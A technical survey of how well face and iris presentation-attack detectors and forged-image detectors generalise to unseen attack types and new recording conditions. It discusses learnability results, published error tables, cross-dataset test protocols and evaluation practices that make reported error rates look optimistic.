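### When can a detector learn to reject the unknown?

Machine-learning researchers call the general task out-of-distribution detection: the training data contain only known classes, and the detector must flag inputs from any other class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask when this is possible at all. Let *D* be one possible combination of known and unknown inputs, *R*_D(*h*) the average loss of a detector *h* on that combination, and *A*(*S*) the detector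 that an algorithm *A* produces from a sample *S* of *n* known inputs. The task is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

E[*R*_D(*A*(*S*)) − min_*h* *R*_D(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*), where ε(*n*) falls to 0 as *n* grows,

for every *D* under consideration. In words, with enough data the algorithm must come arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever the unknown inputs turn out to be.

No algorithm can always tell unknown inputs from known ones if the two can overlap. For example, suppose 10% of a bank's genuine selfies are blurry, and half of all presentations are attacks of a type nobody has seen.

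- If the new attacks are always sharp and otherwise easy to recognise, the best detector accepts blurry pictures. Rejecting them would be an avoidable error on 5% of presentations.
- If the new attacks are always blurry, the best detector rejects blurry pictures and errs on 5% of presentations. Accepting them would mean errors on 50%.

The training data are the same genuine selfies in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector. The bank can't tell which case it is in by collecting more genuine selfies.

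Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for some settings where known and unknown inputs never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, the task is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 to the power of 150,528 possible values. A guarantee that depends on this number being finite is of little practical use at any sample size a developer could collect.

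Fang and colleagues do find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. A suitcase X-ray sent to a face check by mistake would be an example. A good mask would not, because it is made to look like a face. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such negative results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This is of limited help to security operators, who don't know which attack is coming and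 so can't tell whether their sample is large enough.

### Unseen face attacks, type by type

Some new attack types share enough traces with known ones for a detector to catch them, but others do not. An average over types therefore understates the risk, just as a pooled APCER does. If a detector misses each of twelve attack types 5% of the time and a thirteenth 50% of the time, the mean is (12 × 5% + 50%)/13, or 8.5%, but an attacker who uses only the thirteenth type succeeds half the time.

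Published results look much like this. SiW-Mv2, the successor to the SiW-M face dataset, has 14 attack types. A leave-one-attack-out test trains a model on all types but one, tests it on the remaining type, and repeats the process for each type. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for its own method and three earlier ones. MD-FAS comes from the paper that introduced SiW-Mv2. The method in the DINO column uses a general-purpose image model, and DINOFAS adapts a newer version of that model. The figures are HTER in per cent.

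| Attack type left out of training | MD-FAS | Meta | DINO | DINOFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny-eye glasses | 29.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 19.6 |
| Paper glasses | 11.9 | 15.2 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Partial attack, eyes | 2.7 | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Partial attack, mouth | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Obfuscation makeup | 1.3 | 45.3 | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| Impersonation makeup | 24.5 | 12.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cosmetic makeup | 10.9 | 12.1 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
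| Half mask | 8.0 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Silicone mask | 9.2 | 13.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Transparent mask | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Paper mask | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mannequin | 4.0 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Replayed video | 17.9 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Printed photo | 9.6 | 1.2 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Mean | 9.4 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Meta's error averages 13.7% but is 45.3% on obfuscation makeup, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. HTER can also hide how many attacks a model misses, because it averages that rate with the rate of rejected genuine users. If Meta rejected 5% of genuine users in the makeup test, it missed about 86% of the attacks. DINOFAS's 19.6% on funny-eye glasses could likewise mean that it missed up to 39% of those attacks, if it rejected no genuine users.

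DINOFAS has the lowest mean error, but DINO has the lower error on its worst attack type (18.9% against 19.6%). The difference is small, but a buyer who expects attackers to look for the weakest point would rank DINO above DINOFAS. The weak points also vary between methods. MD-FAS has almost no trouble with obfuscation makeup, the type on which Meta nearly fails completely. A developer therefore can't use one detector's results to predict which new attack will defeat another detector.

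These tests are still fairly easy, because the model has seen 13 other types from the same dataset. In *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) change both the capture conditions and the attack types. They train on a single dataset of mainly printed photos and replayed videos, then test on SiW-Mv2 or on HQ-WMCA, a dataset whose attacks include masks, makeup, wigs and tattoos. Averaged over four choices of training dataset, their method's HTER is 22.3% on SiW-Mv2 and 22.5% on HQ-WMCA. The fifteen earlier methods in their comparison average between 32% and 49% on SiW-Mv2.

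Results depend heavily on the training data. On SiW-Mv2, the same method has an HTER of 10.1% after training on one dataset and 29.4% after training on another, although both contain photo and video attacks. FoundPAD, an earlier method built on a large pretrained model, has an average HTER of 49% in this test and an AUC of 52%, so no threshold would make it accurate. Two versions of FoundPAD in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues average 10 to 11% on new datasets that contain mostly familiar attack types. Those versions were trained on three datasets instead of one, so the new attack types explain only part of the gap.

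With their most successful training dataset, Jiang and colleagues report the highest error rates for obfuscation and cosmetic makeup, followed by paper glasses, live faces and funny-eye glasses. Most other types stay below 3%. They hypothesise that many new attacks combine familiar cues in new ways. A silicone mask can have a rigid shape, odd reflections and altered skin texture, and related cues occur separately in prints and replays. Makeup leaves most of a live face unchanged, so there are far fewer cues to recognise.

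The hypothesis fits the low error rates for masks. It fits the table above less well. Leaving out printed photos produces an error of 9.9% for DINOFAS and 14.0% for DINO, even though the training data still contain replayed videos, which are just as flat. Detectors may struggle with an attack type missing from their training data even if they would detect it easily after training on it.

### The same test on irises

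The starkest published example comes from iris scanners, although it is now four years old. In *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), Boyd, Speth and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame combined 26 public datasets with about 150,000 new pictures. After removing duplicates, they had 458,790 images, including seven attack types. When all seven were in the training data, a network called D-NetPAD missed 0.18% of attacks and rejected 0.06% of bona fide irises.

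The team then left one attack type at a time out of training, along with any mixed category that would have exposed the model to it. They tested D-NetPAD on the missing type and on 5,331 bona fide images from a separate collection. It rejected fewer than 1% of the bona fide images in every run. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and the number of images.

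| Attack type left out of training | Attacks missed by D-NetPAD |
|---|---|
| Textured contact lenses | 99.8% |
| Synthetic iris images | 98%* |
| Printed pictures of eyes with textured lenses | 97.6% |
| Paper printouts | 75.1% |
| Diseased eyes | over 50% |
| Eyes photographed after death | 43%* |
| Artificial eyes | 38%* |

Textured contact lenses are hard to detect because manufacturers design them to look like a natural iris. Failing to detect paper printouts is harder to excuse, since the signs of printing cover the whole picture. Some of the pictures taken after death even show the metal retractors that held the eye open. A person would notice the retractors at once, but no training image labeled "attack" contained one.

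Another test in the same study helps to separate the effect of new attack types from that of new data sources. The researchers trained D-NetPAD on all seven attack types and tested it on images from an international competition, which came from independent sources but mostly showed known types. The new sources raised the share of attacks missed from 0.18% to 12.1%, whereas leaving an attack type out of training raised it to at least 38%.

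Boyd and colleagues also combined three detectors in several ways and report results for three combinations. One missed only 20.3% of the printouts and 11.7% of the post-mortem images when the attack type was absent from training. However, it rejected between 10% and 18% of bona fide irises across the seven tests, so part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold. This combination looked like the worst of the three when training included all attack types, so a developer who relied on that test would have discarded it.

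### Forged pictures from a new family of generators

The synthetic irises in that test are computer-generated, and detectors of forged photographs have the same difficulty with new kinds of generated images. Generators of the same family build images in similar ways, so they can leave similar regularities in the fine detail. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, leave different traces from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

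Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, trained a network to separate real photographs from GAN images, then tested it on images from newer kinds of generator, including diffusion models. The network tended to classify these as real. They concluded that it had learned to recognise the traces of GAN images and put everything else in the "real" class, which they describe as a "sink". The training data had not required it to learn what makes a photograph real.

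Suppose a simplified detector scores images only by the strength of the GAN trace. Photographs score around 0, GAN images score around 3, and the threshold is 1.5. A diffusion image without that trace also scores around 0, so the detector accepts it as readily as a photograph. Adding more photographs to the training set would not change this, because they also score around 0. Adding diffusion images would help against diffusion models, but the detector could still accept images from the next family of generators for the same reason.

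The mechanism does not depend on the generators of 2023, which are now out of date. It also explains why a "real" result is weaker evidence than a "fake" one. The detector returns "fake" when it finds a trace it learned in training. It may return "real" only because it found no such trace, which also happens when a platform's compression has erased the traces.

### One-class detection and its false alarms

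If the attacks are unpredictable, a developer can try to model only the bona fide inputs. One-class detection estimates the distribution of bona fide inputs, *p*(*x* | bona fide), and rejects any input that is too improbable. It needs no attack examples, and the developer can set the threshold to reject, say, 1% of the bona fide training data. The approach doesn't automatically solve the problem of open space. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a linear one-class support vector machine, a common method, still accepts everything on one side of a plane.

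An invented example shows the benefit and drawback of this approach. A PAD system measures ten independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for live faces on the original camera. The known attack raises only feature 1, by three standard deviations. A two-class detector trained on this attack uses only feature 1. Nothing in a one-class detector's training data favors any feature, so it sums the squares of all ten and rejects inputs with large totals. Each detector's threshold rejects 1% of live faces on the original camera.

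| Shown to the camera | Rejected by two-class detector | Rejected by one-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| Live face, original camera | 1% | 1% |
| Known attack (feature 1 up by 3) | 75% | 26% |
| Subtle new attack (feature 2 up by 3) | 1% | 26% |
| Crude new attack (features 2 to 10 up by 2) | 1% | 98% |
| Live face, new camera (all ten features up by 1) | 9% | 30% |

The one-class detector catches nearly all the crude new attacks, which the two-class detector accepts as readily as live faces. But its detection rate on the known attack is much lower, because nine irrelevant features add noise to the total. On the new camera it rejects 30% of honest customers, more than the 26% of subtle attacks it catches. The total measures how unusual a picture is, and a harmless change of camera can make a picture more unusual than an attack does.

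An operator can repair some of this damage without any attack examples by collecting bona fide pictures from the new camera, estimating their distribution again and resetting the threshold. *S-Adapter* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists adaptation with only real faces among the settings that researchers already study. Somebody has to check that the new pictures are bona fide, since any attack among them would make similar attacks look normal.

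Early experiments with faces broadly support the trade-off in the table. *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (George, Mostaani and colleagues, 2019) reports that one-class classifiers did better than two-class ones on unseen attacks in a study by Arashloo and colleagues. *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (George and Marcel, 2020) adds that these one-class classifiers did worse on known attacks. But the advantage on unseen attacks is not universal. Boyd and colleagues cite a 2016 iris study in which a one-class approach had a higher error rate than a conventional one, with results that varied by attack type and by the features used.

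George and Marcel try to keep the advantages of both approaches by using known attacks to learn better features. Let *D* be a picture's distance from the centre of the bona fide class in the network's feature space. They start from a loss of ½*D*² for a bona fide picture and ½ max(0, *m* − *D*)² for an attack, where *m* is a chosen margin. Training therefore pulls bona fide pictures together and pushes attacks at least *m* away from the centre. It does not force the attacks into a single cluster, since masks, prints and makeup have little in common. A one-class model of the bona fide features then classifies each picture as bona fide or an attack.

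Boyd and colleagues also tested a detector whose first stage learned only to reconstruct live irises. Attack examples were used only in the second stage, to train an ordinary two-class classifier on the first stage's features. When paper printouts were missing from training, the detector still missed 81% of them. Learning the features from live irises alone did not help much when a two-class classifier made the final decision.

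DINOFAS is a recent variant of the combined approach. It scores each face by its distance, from 0 to 2, from a learned prototype of live faces. Training penalizes live faces increasingly as their distance rises above about 0.5, and attacks as theirs falls below about 1.6, with five times the weight on attacks. The accepted region is therefore bounded, unlike the half-plane in the first example. But the boundary lies in the network's feature space, and nothing prevents the network from mapping a new kind of attack close to the prototype. DINOFAS's error of 19.6% on funny-eye glasses, against 0.4% on silicone masks, suggests that this still happens with some attack types.

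## What do cross-dataset and open-world tests measure?

The error rates in the previous section are not directly comparable because some tests changed only the attack type, while others also changed the camera, the room and the people.

Let *e* stand for a set of conditions: certain cameras, places, people and attacks. If *A*(*S*) is again the detector that a training method *A* produces from source data *S*, a test on data from *e* estimates

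*R*(*A*(*S*), *e*)

the error rate of that detector under those conditions. A bank wants to know this quantity for its own customers and for next year's attacks. No public dataset contains either, so researchers substitute another *e*, and the protocols below differ mainly in how far it lies from *S*.

### Tests within one dataset

The least demanding test splits the volunteers in one dataset into a training group and a test group. It estimates the error rate for new people from the same pool, with the same cameras, rooms and attack props. All of a person's videos must go in the same group, because if frames from one video end up in both, the test partly measures whether the detector recognises a video it was trained on.

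*Multi-domain Learning for Updating Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the SiW-Mv2 dataset, which has 785 videos of 493 live people and 915 attack videos. The first of its three protocols, Protocol I, is a split of this kind. The paper's baseline detector, listed as MD-FAS in the previous section, has a mean error (the mean of APCER and BPCER) of 2.6% on Protocol I.

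The four OULU-NPU protocols described earlier also stay within one dataset. Three each change one thing (the lighting and background, the attack devices or the phone) and hold nearly everything else constant, which is rare in this field. The fourth makes all three changes at once. But the protocols cover a very small range of conditions. The lighting protocol has only one training and test pair, so its result applies to one particular session. The phone protocol averages over six phones, all from 2017 or earlier.

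The older SiW dataset, with 165 people, has three protocols, which Feng and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. The first trains on the first 60 frames of each video, where people move little, and tests on all frames, including those with large changes of pose and expression. The second holds out one of four display devices for testing. The third is a leave-one-attack-out test with only two attack types, training on either printed photos or replayed videos and testing on the other.

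### Whole datasets as test conditions

Most papers on domain generalization in face PAD use a protocol called MICO or OCIM, named after the initials of its four datasets. Researchers train on three of them, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each dataset has been the test set. The details below come from *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues, 2019) and *Hyperbolic Face Anti-Spoofing* (Han, Cai and colleagues, 2023).

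| Dataset | Year | People | Filmed with | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD (M) | 2015 | 35 | Laptop webcam, Nexus 5 phone | Printed photos; videos on an iPad Air and an iPhone 5S |
| Replay-Attack (I, for the Idiap institute) | 2012 | 50 | Laptop webcam | Printed photos; replays on an iPad and an iPhone 3GS |
| CASIA-FASD (C) | 2012 | 50 | Several image qualities | Warped photos, cut photos; videos on an iPad |
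| OULU-NPU (O) | 2017 | 55 | Six phones | Two kinds of print, two kinds of replay |

The cameras, rooms, people and file formats all change between training and test, but the attacks hardly change because all four datasets use photo and video attacks. MICO therefore estimates how well a training method works under new recording conditions when the attacks are familiar.

The average score describes the training method rather than any single detector, because each run trains a new one. A vendor with all four datasets would probably train on all of them, and MICO never tests a detector trained that way.

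It is also an average of only four observations, however many images each dataset contains. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) reports HTERs of 8.9%, 9.8%, 4.5% and 7.4% for its detector when M, I, C and O are the targets, with thresholds set on the test data. The mean is 7.6%. If the datasets were a random sample of the conditions a detector might meet, a 95% confidence interval for the mean over those conditions would run from about 4% to 11%. But the datasets are a convenience sample, published by four research groups between 2012 and 2017, with 190 people in total.

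A harder version of MICO uses only M and I for training and tests on C and O. The same detector's HTER rises from 4.5% to 8.3% on C and from 7.4% to 12.1% on O. This version is meant to show what happens when a developer has less varied training data, but it also reduces the amount of data. With C as the target, dropping O from the training set removes about three quarters of the videos, so part of the increase in error may come from training on fewer videos.

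A cross-dataset test can't show which change caused an error. Costa-Pazo and colleagues complained in 2019 that too many uncontrolled factors vary in these tests. They merged ten datasets, labelled every video by attack, capture device, lighting and face size, then selected training and test videos by label. For example, they called a face small if the eyes were less than 120 pixels apart and large if they were more than 240 pixels apart. A detector based on colour and texture had an HTER of 8.3% when they trained it on small and medium faces and tested it on large ones. Its HTER was 25.5% when they trained it on large and medium faces and tested it on small ones.

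That detector is long out of date, but the comparison shows that a shift can be much harder to handle in one direction than the other. The comparison doesn't completely isolate face size, because large and small faces may come from different datasets, with different cameras and attacks. Sorting existing videos by label can't fully replace filming the same people and attacks under both conditions, as the OULU-NPU team did.

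### Leaving out attack types

Protocol II of SiW-Mv2 is the leave-one-attack-out test from the previous section, with 80% of the live subjects used for training and the other 20% for testing. Each run estimates the error rate for one unfamiliar attack type under familiar recording conditions. The mean over all 14 runs would be the expected error if attackers picked one of the 14 types at random. The baseline of Guo and colleagues has a mean error of 9.4%, compared with 2.6% when the training data include all types.

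Some individual estimates rest on very few examples. SiW-Mv2 has 17 silicone-mask videos of four people and 17 paper-mask videos of six people. If a detector caught all 17 silicone-mask videos, its true miss rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, assuming the videos are independent. If all videos of the same person succeed or fail together, there are only four independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

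The result also depends on how the dataset's creators divided attacks into types. Han and colleagues point out that one can group attacks by shape, by material or by how much of the face they cover, and that no single grouping fits them all. In WMCA, a dataset with seven attack types, the test that leaves out paper masks still has rigid masks and printed photos, which are also made of paper, in the training data. If the researchers had grouped attacks by material and left out everything made of paper, the paper masks would probably have been harder to detect.

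Protocol III of SiW-Mv2 trains on a source subset and tests on five subsets. One matches the source, and the other four each introduce a different change. The table gives the baseline detector's mean error.

| Test subset | What changes | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nothing | 2.2% |
| Attack type | Adds mannequins, cosmetic makeup and funny-eye glasses | 14.9% |
| Ethnicity | Share of African American people rises from 1.1% to 52.3% | 15.0% |
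| Age | Many more people over 50 | 7.7% |
| Lighting | New lighting conditions | 3.8% |

This is the only protocol in this section designed to measure the effect of a change in who the users are. For this detector, the effect was as large as that of new attack types. But the estimate is rough. The ethnicity subset has only 27 people in its test portion, and Guo and colleagues note that printed photos and replayed videos make up a large part of it, so the mix of attacks changes too. They assigned ages with software and grouped lighting conditions with a clustering algorithm. The five subsets are parts of SiW-Mv2 according to the supplement, but come from SiW-Mv2, SiW and OULU-NPU according to the main text, so it is somewhat unclear which videos the scores refer to.

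### New datasets with new attacks

Han and colleagues change the dataset and the attacks at the same time. They use WMCA, with 1,679 short videos; PADISI-Face, with nine attack types; and SiW-M, the predecessor of SiW-Mv2, with 968 attack videos of 13 types. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives six combinations, and training on two and testing on the third gives three more.

They call these tests "attack-agnostic", which is more accurate than "unseen" because the datasets share some attacks. All three contain printed photos, for instance, but only PADISI-Face has tattoos. The score therefore estimates the error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks under new conditions. The open-world test by Jiang and colleagues, described in the previous section, has less overlap.

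Changing both things at once is realistic, but it makes a failure harder to explain. Suppose a detector has these error rates:

| | Familiar attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar camera | 2% | 10% |
| New camera | 6% | 25% |

The new camera alone adds 4 percentage points, and the new attack alone adds 8. If the effects added up, the error with both would be 14%. It is 25%, and the extra 11 points appear only when the two changes occur together, perhaps because the new camera blurs the few traces that the new attack shares with familiar ones. A cross-dataset test with only new attacks gives only the 25% figure, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether to collect data with more phones or more masks.

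*From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest protocol here, training on one dataset and testing on eleven. The training set is CelebA-Spoof, a large collection with ten attack types. The test sets are the four MICO datasets, SiW, Rose-Youtu, WMCA, SiW-Mv2 and three collections of mask attacks: HKBU-MARs, CASIA-SURF-3DMask and HiFiMask. According to the paper, CASIA-SURF-3DMask and HKBU-MARs contain attack types absent from CelebA-Spoof.

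This is closer than MICO to the situation of a vendor who sells one product to many customers, because all eleven scores in a run come from the same detector. Zhang and colleagues train the detector three times from different random starting points and average the results. The overall score weights each dataset equally. Their method's average HTER of 7.5% includes 0.0% on CASIA-FASD and 18.0% on HiFiMask, so a list with more mask datasets would probably have given the same detector a worse average.

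### Forged pictures and videos

Researchers studying forged media have one advantage over those studying PAD because they can apply several forgery methods to the same original video. FaceForensics++ (Rössler et al., 2019) alters 1,000 YouTube videos with four methods, two that swap faces and two that transfer expressions from one face to another, and provides the results at three levels of compression.

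This lets researchers change one factor at a time. Training on three manipulation methods and testing on the fourth changes the method but not the kind of source video. Training on lightly compressed files and testing on heavily compressed ones changes only the processing. Both tests estimate error rates for faces in YouTube videos from before 2019, altered with methods of that period.

The more common test is to train on FaceForensics++ and evaluate on later datasets, such as Celeb-DF and the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) dataset. Celeb-DF contains celebrity face swaps made with an improved method, and DFDC contains videos of paid actors altered with several methods. People, cameras, generators and compression all change, so the score is hard to interpret for the same reason as a cross-dataset score for face PAD. It estimates how well a detector trained on one collection works on one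 particular later collection. Both datasets appeared within about a year of FaceForensics++, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will work on generators that appeared several years later.

DF40, a benchmark that Zhiyuan Yan and colleagues published in 2024, widens the range of generators to 40 methods. Ten swap faces, 13 transfer expressions or movements, 12 synthesise whole faces and five edit existing ones. DF40 applies many of these methods to source material from both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. Its first three protocols test the combinations missing from the camera example: new methods on familiar source material, familiar methods on new source material, and both changes together. A fourth trains a detector on one method and tests it on the others. DF40 can therefore show whether a detector fails because of the generator or because of the source material. Its results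 apply only to methods that existed by 2024.

### What changes and what stays fixed

In the table, "same pool" means that the test uses different people from the same group of volunteers or source videos. "File processing" refers to how the images were compressed and stored before researchers cropped and resized them.

| Protocol | Camera | Scene and light | People | Attack type or generator | File processing |
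|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split within one dataset | same | same | same pool | same | same |
| OULU-NPU: light | same | new | same pool | same | same |
| OULU-NPU: printer and display | same | same | same pool | same types, new devices | same |
| OULU-NPU: phone | new | same | same pool | same | varies with phone |
| OULU-NPU: all together | new | new | same pool | same types, new devices | varies with phone |
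| MICO, with three or two training datasets | new | new | new | mostly same | new |
| Leave-one-attack-out | same | mostly same | same pool | new | same |
| SiW-Mv2 Protocol III | mostly same | new in one subset | new mix in two subsets | new in one subset | mostly same |
| WMCA, PADISI-Face and SiW-M | new | new | new | partly new | new |
| CelebA-Spoof to eleven datasets | new | new | new | partly new | new |
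| FaceForensics++: one method left out | same | same | same pool | new | same |
| FaceForensics++ to later datasets | new | new | new | mostly new | new |
| DF40: new methods, familiar source | same | same | same pool | new | mostly same |
| DF40: familiar methods, new source | new | new | new | same | new |
| DF40: both new | new | new | new | new | new |

### Three meanings of "open-world"

Papers use "open-world" and related terms for three different problems. In one, the test contains **new classes**, such as a type of mask absent from training. Leave-one-attack-out tests and DF40's tests of new forgery methods on familiar material measure the effect of new classes almost in isolation.

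Other tests contain **new conditions**. The OULU-NPU protocols test individual changes of this kind, and MICO tests many at once. A good MICO score is no evidence about silicone masks, because none of its four datasets contains one. Tests on WMCA, PADISI-Face and SiW-M combine new classes with new conditions, as do the eleven-dataset protocol and most tests of FaceForensics++ detectors on later collections.

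The remaining meaning is **a stream that changes over time**. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult used "open world recognition" in this sense in 2015: a system has to notice unknown inputs, obtain labels for them, and add the new classes to what it already knows. A test would divide dated material into periods and score each version of the detector on the period after its last update:

(1/*T*) · Σₜ *R*(*f*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

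Here *f*ₜ₋₁ is the detector at the end of period *t* − 1, and *e*ₜ is whatever arrives in period *t*. None of the protocols in the table works this way. MICO ignores chronological order, and its training datasets are all older than the test dataset only when OULU-NPU is the target. In the eleven-dataset protocol, eight of the targets are older than CelebA-Spoof (2020).

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest, though it includes only one update. They trained a detector on source data, updated it using only data from a new domain, and tested it on both domains. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.5%, ordinary further training raised the average detection rate on the new domains from 81.8% to 92.0% but lowered the rate on the source domain from 97.2% to 74.8%. Machine-learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. A test on the new domain alone would have shown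 only the improvement. In a real stream, the detector would go through many such updates, and some labels would arrive weeks late, after a customer had reported a fraud.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

None of these protocols tests an attacker who adapts to the detector. The printed-photo attacks in OULU-NPU were filmed in 2017, and every later detector is tested on the same recordings, with no chance to improve the attacks it rejects. The APCER is therefore an average over attacks made without knowledge of the detector, whereas an attacker with the bank's app on his own phone can look for the attack most likely to succeed.

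Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since the same bad print may fail every time. But an attacker who changes the paper, the lamp or the angle after each rejection may do better than this calculation suggests. Banks can limit the number of attempts, but a dataset score does not include the effect of retries or of such limits.

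A test of adaptation would need people who can see the detector's responses and have the time and money to change their attacks. The result would depend on their skill and on what they are allowed to see, because a score after every attempt is far more useful to them than a bare rejection. The test would also have to be repeated for each detector, because an attack tuned to one might fail against another. A fixed dataset gives every research group the same test at almost no cost, which helps explain why nearly all the published comparisons use one.

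## Why can a good cross-dataset score mislead?

Because public datasets come with labels, a researcher can consult the labelled target data while still making decisions about the detector. A vendor has no labelled attacks from next year's customers. Several practices in PAD research rely on access to target labels, and most of them make the published error rate lower than the one a customer would experience.

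### Choosing the model on the test set

A network passes through its training images many times, and the developer can save a snapshot of the model after each pass. Snapshots that fit the training data almost equally well can have very different error rates on a new dataset. According to Sun and colleagues, researchers in face presentation attack detection (PAD) conventionally report the snapshot with the lowest error on the target dataset. A vendor can't choose a snapshot this way, because it would need data from the customer's future attacks.

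Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting the mean over the last ten epochs, once training has converged or reached its maximum length. *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (Le and Woo, 2024) uses this procedure for its method, GAC-FAS. The table gives the average HTER over the four MICO tests. "Ordinary training" means minimising the average error on the pooled training data, with no special technique for new domains.

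| Method | Best snapshot | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SSDG-R | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| SSAN-R | 9.8% | 27.3% |
| PatchNet | 10.9% | 28.9% |
| SA-FAS (Sun and colleagues) | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| GAC-FAS (Le and Woo) | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary training | – | 17.2% |

The error rates rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, and the methods' ranking changes. SSAN-R beats SSDG-R by 1.5 percentage points on best snapshots but is 6.8 points worse over the last ten epochs. Selecting snapshots the same way for every method therefore doesn't cancel out the bias, because some methods gain far more from the selection than others.

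Part of the gain from picking the best snapshot is luck. Suppose 100 snapshots all have a true error of 15%, and their test scores scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest score will then be about 10% on average. But luck can't explain all of the gain, because PatchNet's best snapshot has an error of 7.1% on MSU-MFSD, while its last ten epochs average 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. The network may have been better on new data early in training, before it overfitted the training data. The two figures may also come from different runs. Later papers repeat the older methods' best-snapshot figures unchanged, whereas the last-ten-epoch figures presumably come from new runs by Sun and colleagues, who had less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

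The mean over the last ten epochs may therefore be too pessimistic, since a competent developer would try to stop training at a better moment. The difficulty is finding that moment without the target data. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz made this point about computer vision in general in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), where they argue that a domain-generalization method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing the model. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares methods on seven collections of images under three such rules:

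- choose the model that does best on held-out images from the training domains;
- leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that work best on the domains left out;
- use labelled images from the test domain, but look only once per training run, at the final snapshot.

They regard the last rule as an optimistic reference point, yet even this rule forbids choosing the best epoch on the test data, which PAD papers do. Their main finding was that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. The PAD results above partly support this. Over the last ten epochs, ordinary training has a lower error than SSDG-R, SSAN-R and PatchNet, which all use special techniques, but SA-FAS has an error about three points lower than ordinary training.

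The leave-one-domain-out rule would be easy to apply to MICO. With MSU-MFSD as the target, a developer could train on two of the other datasets, check every epoch on the third, and repeat until each of the three had been held out once. The developer would then train on all three for the number of epochs that gave the lowest average error. This would take three extra training runs and no target images.

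Practice has only partly changed since 2023. Le and Woo report both best-snapshot and converged figures, but their main comparison still uses the best snapshots. They also show how the error on OULU-NPU changes with their method's two main settings, which they say they did not tune separately for each test. *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) also averages the last ten evaluations, and reports an HTER of 3.4% at the best snapshot and 5.3% at convergence. In their 2026 benchmark of pretrained models, however, Feng and colleagues compare their detector's 7.6% with best-snapshot figures of 7.8% for SA-FAS and 6.5% for GAC-FAS. They stop their own training after 20 epochs without improvement but don't name the data on which they judge improvement, so a reader can't tell whether the figures are comparable.

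### Where the threshold comes from

HTER depends on a threshold, which papers choose in at least four ways. Feng and colleagues set it where the two error rates on the test set are equal, which makes HTER the same as EER and requires the label of every test image. *Deep Transfer Across Domains for Face Anti-spoofing* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a development set. MSU-MFSD has no development set, so the paper makes one from half of its test set. Han and colleagues fix the threshold at 0.5 for every dataset. *Federated Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020) sets it using the training datasets.

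Shao and colleagues also report EER and AUC, so their results show how much the choice matters. The networks are old and weak by current standards, but all three figures in each row below come from the same network.

| Trained on → tested on | HTER, threshold from training data | EER on test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD → MSU-MFSD | 27.1% | 24.7% | 82.9% |
| Replay-Attack → MSU-MFSD | 49.1% | 20.0% | 85.9% |
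| CASIA-FASD → OULU-NPU | 34.0% | 21.2% | 84.3% |
| OULU-NPU → CASIA-FASD | 31.3% | 34.7% | 73.2% |

For a customer whose pictures resemble MSU-MFSD, the detector trained on Replay-Attack looks better than the one trained on CASIA-FASD by both EER and AUC. But with the threshold set on its training data, it is barely better than chance. As in the earlier shifted-score example, these real scores still separate the classes fairly well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. The last row shows that a threshold from the training data can also give a slightly lower average error than the equal-error threshold, because the equal-error threshold doesn't always minimize average error.

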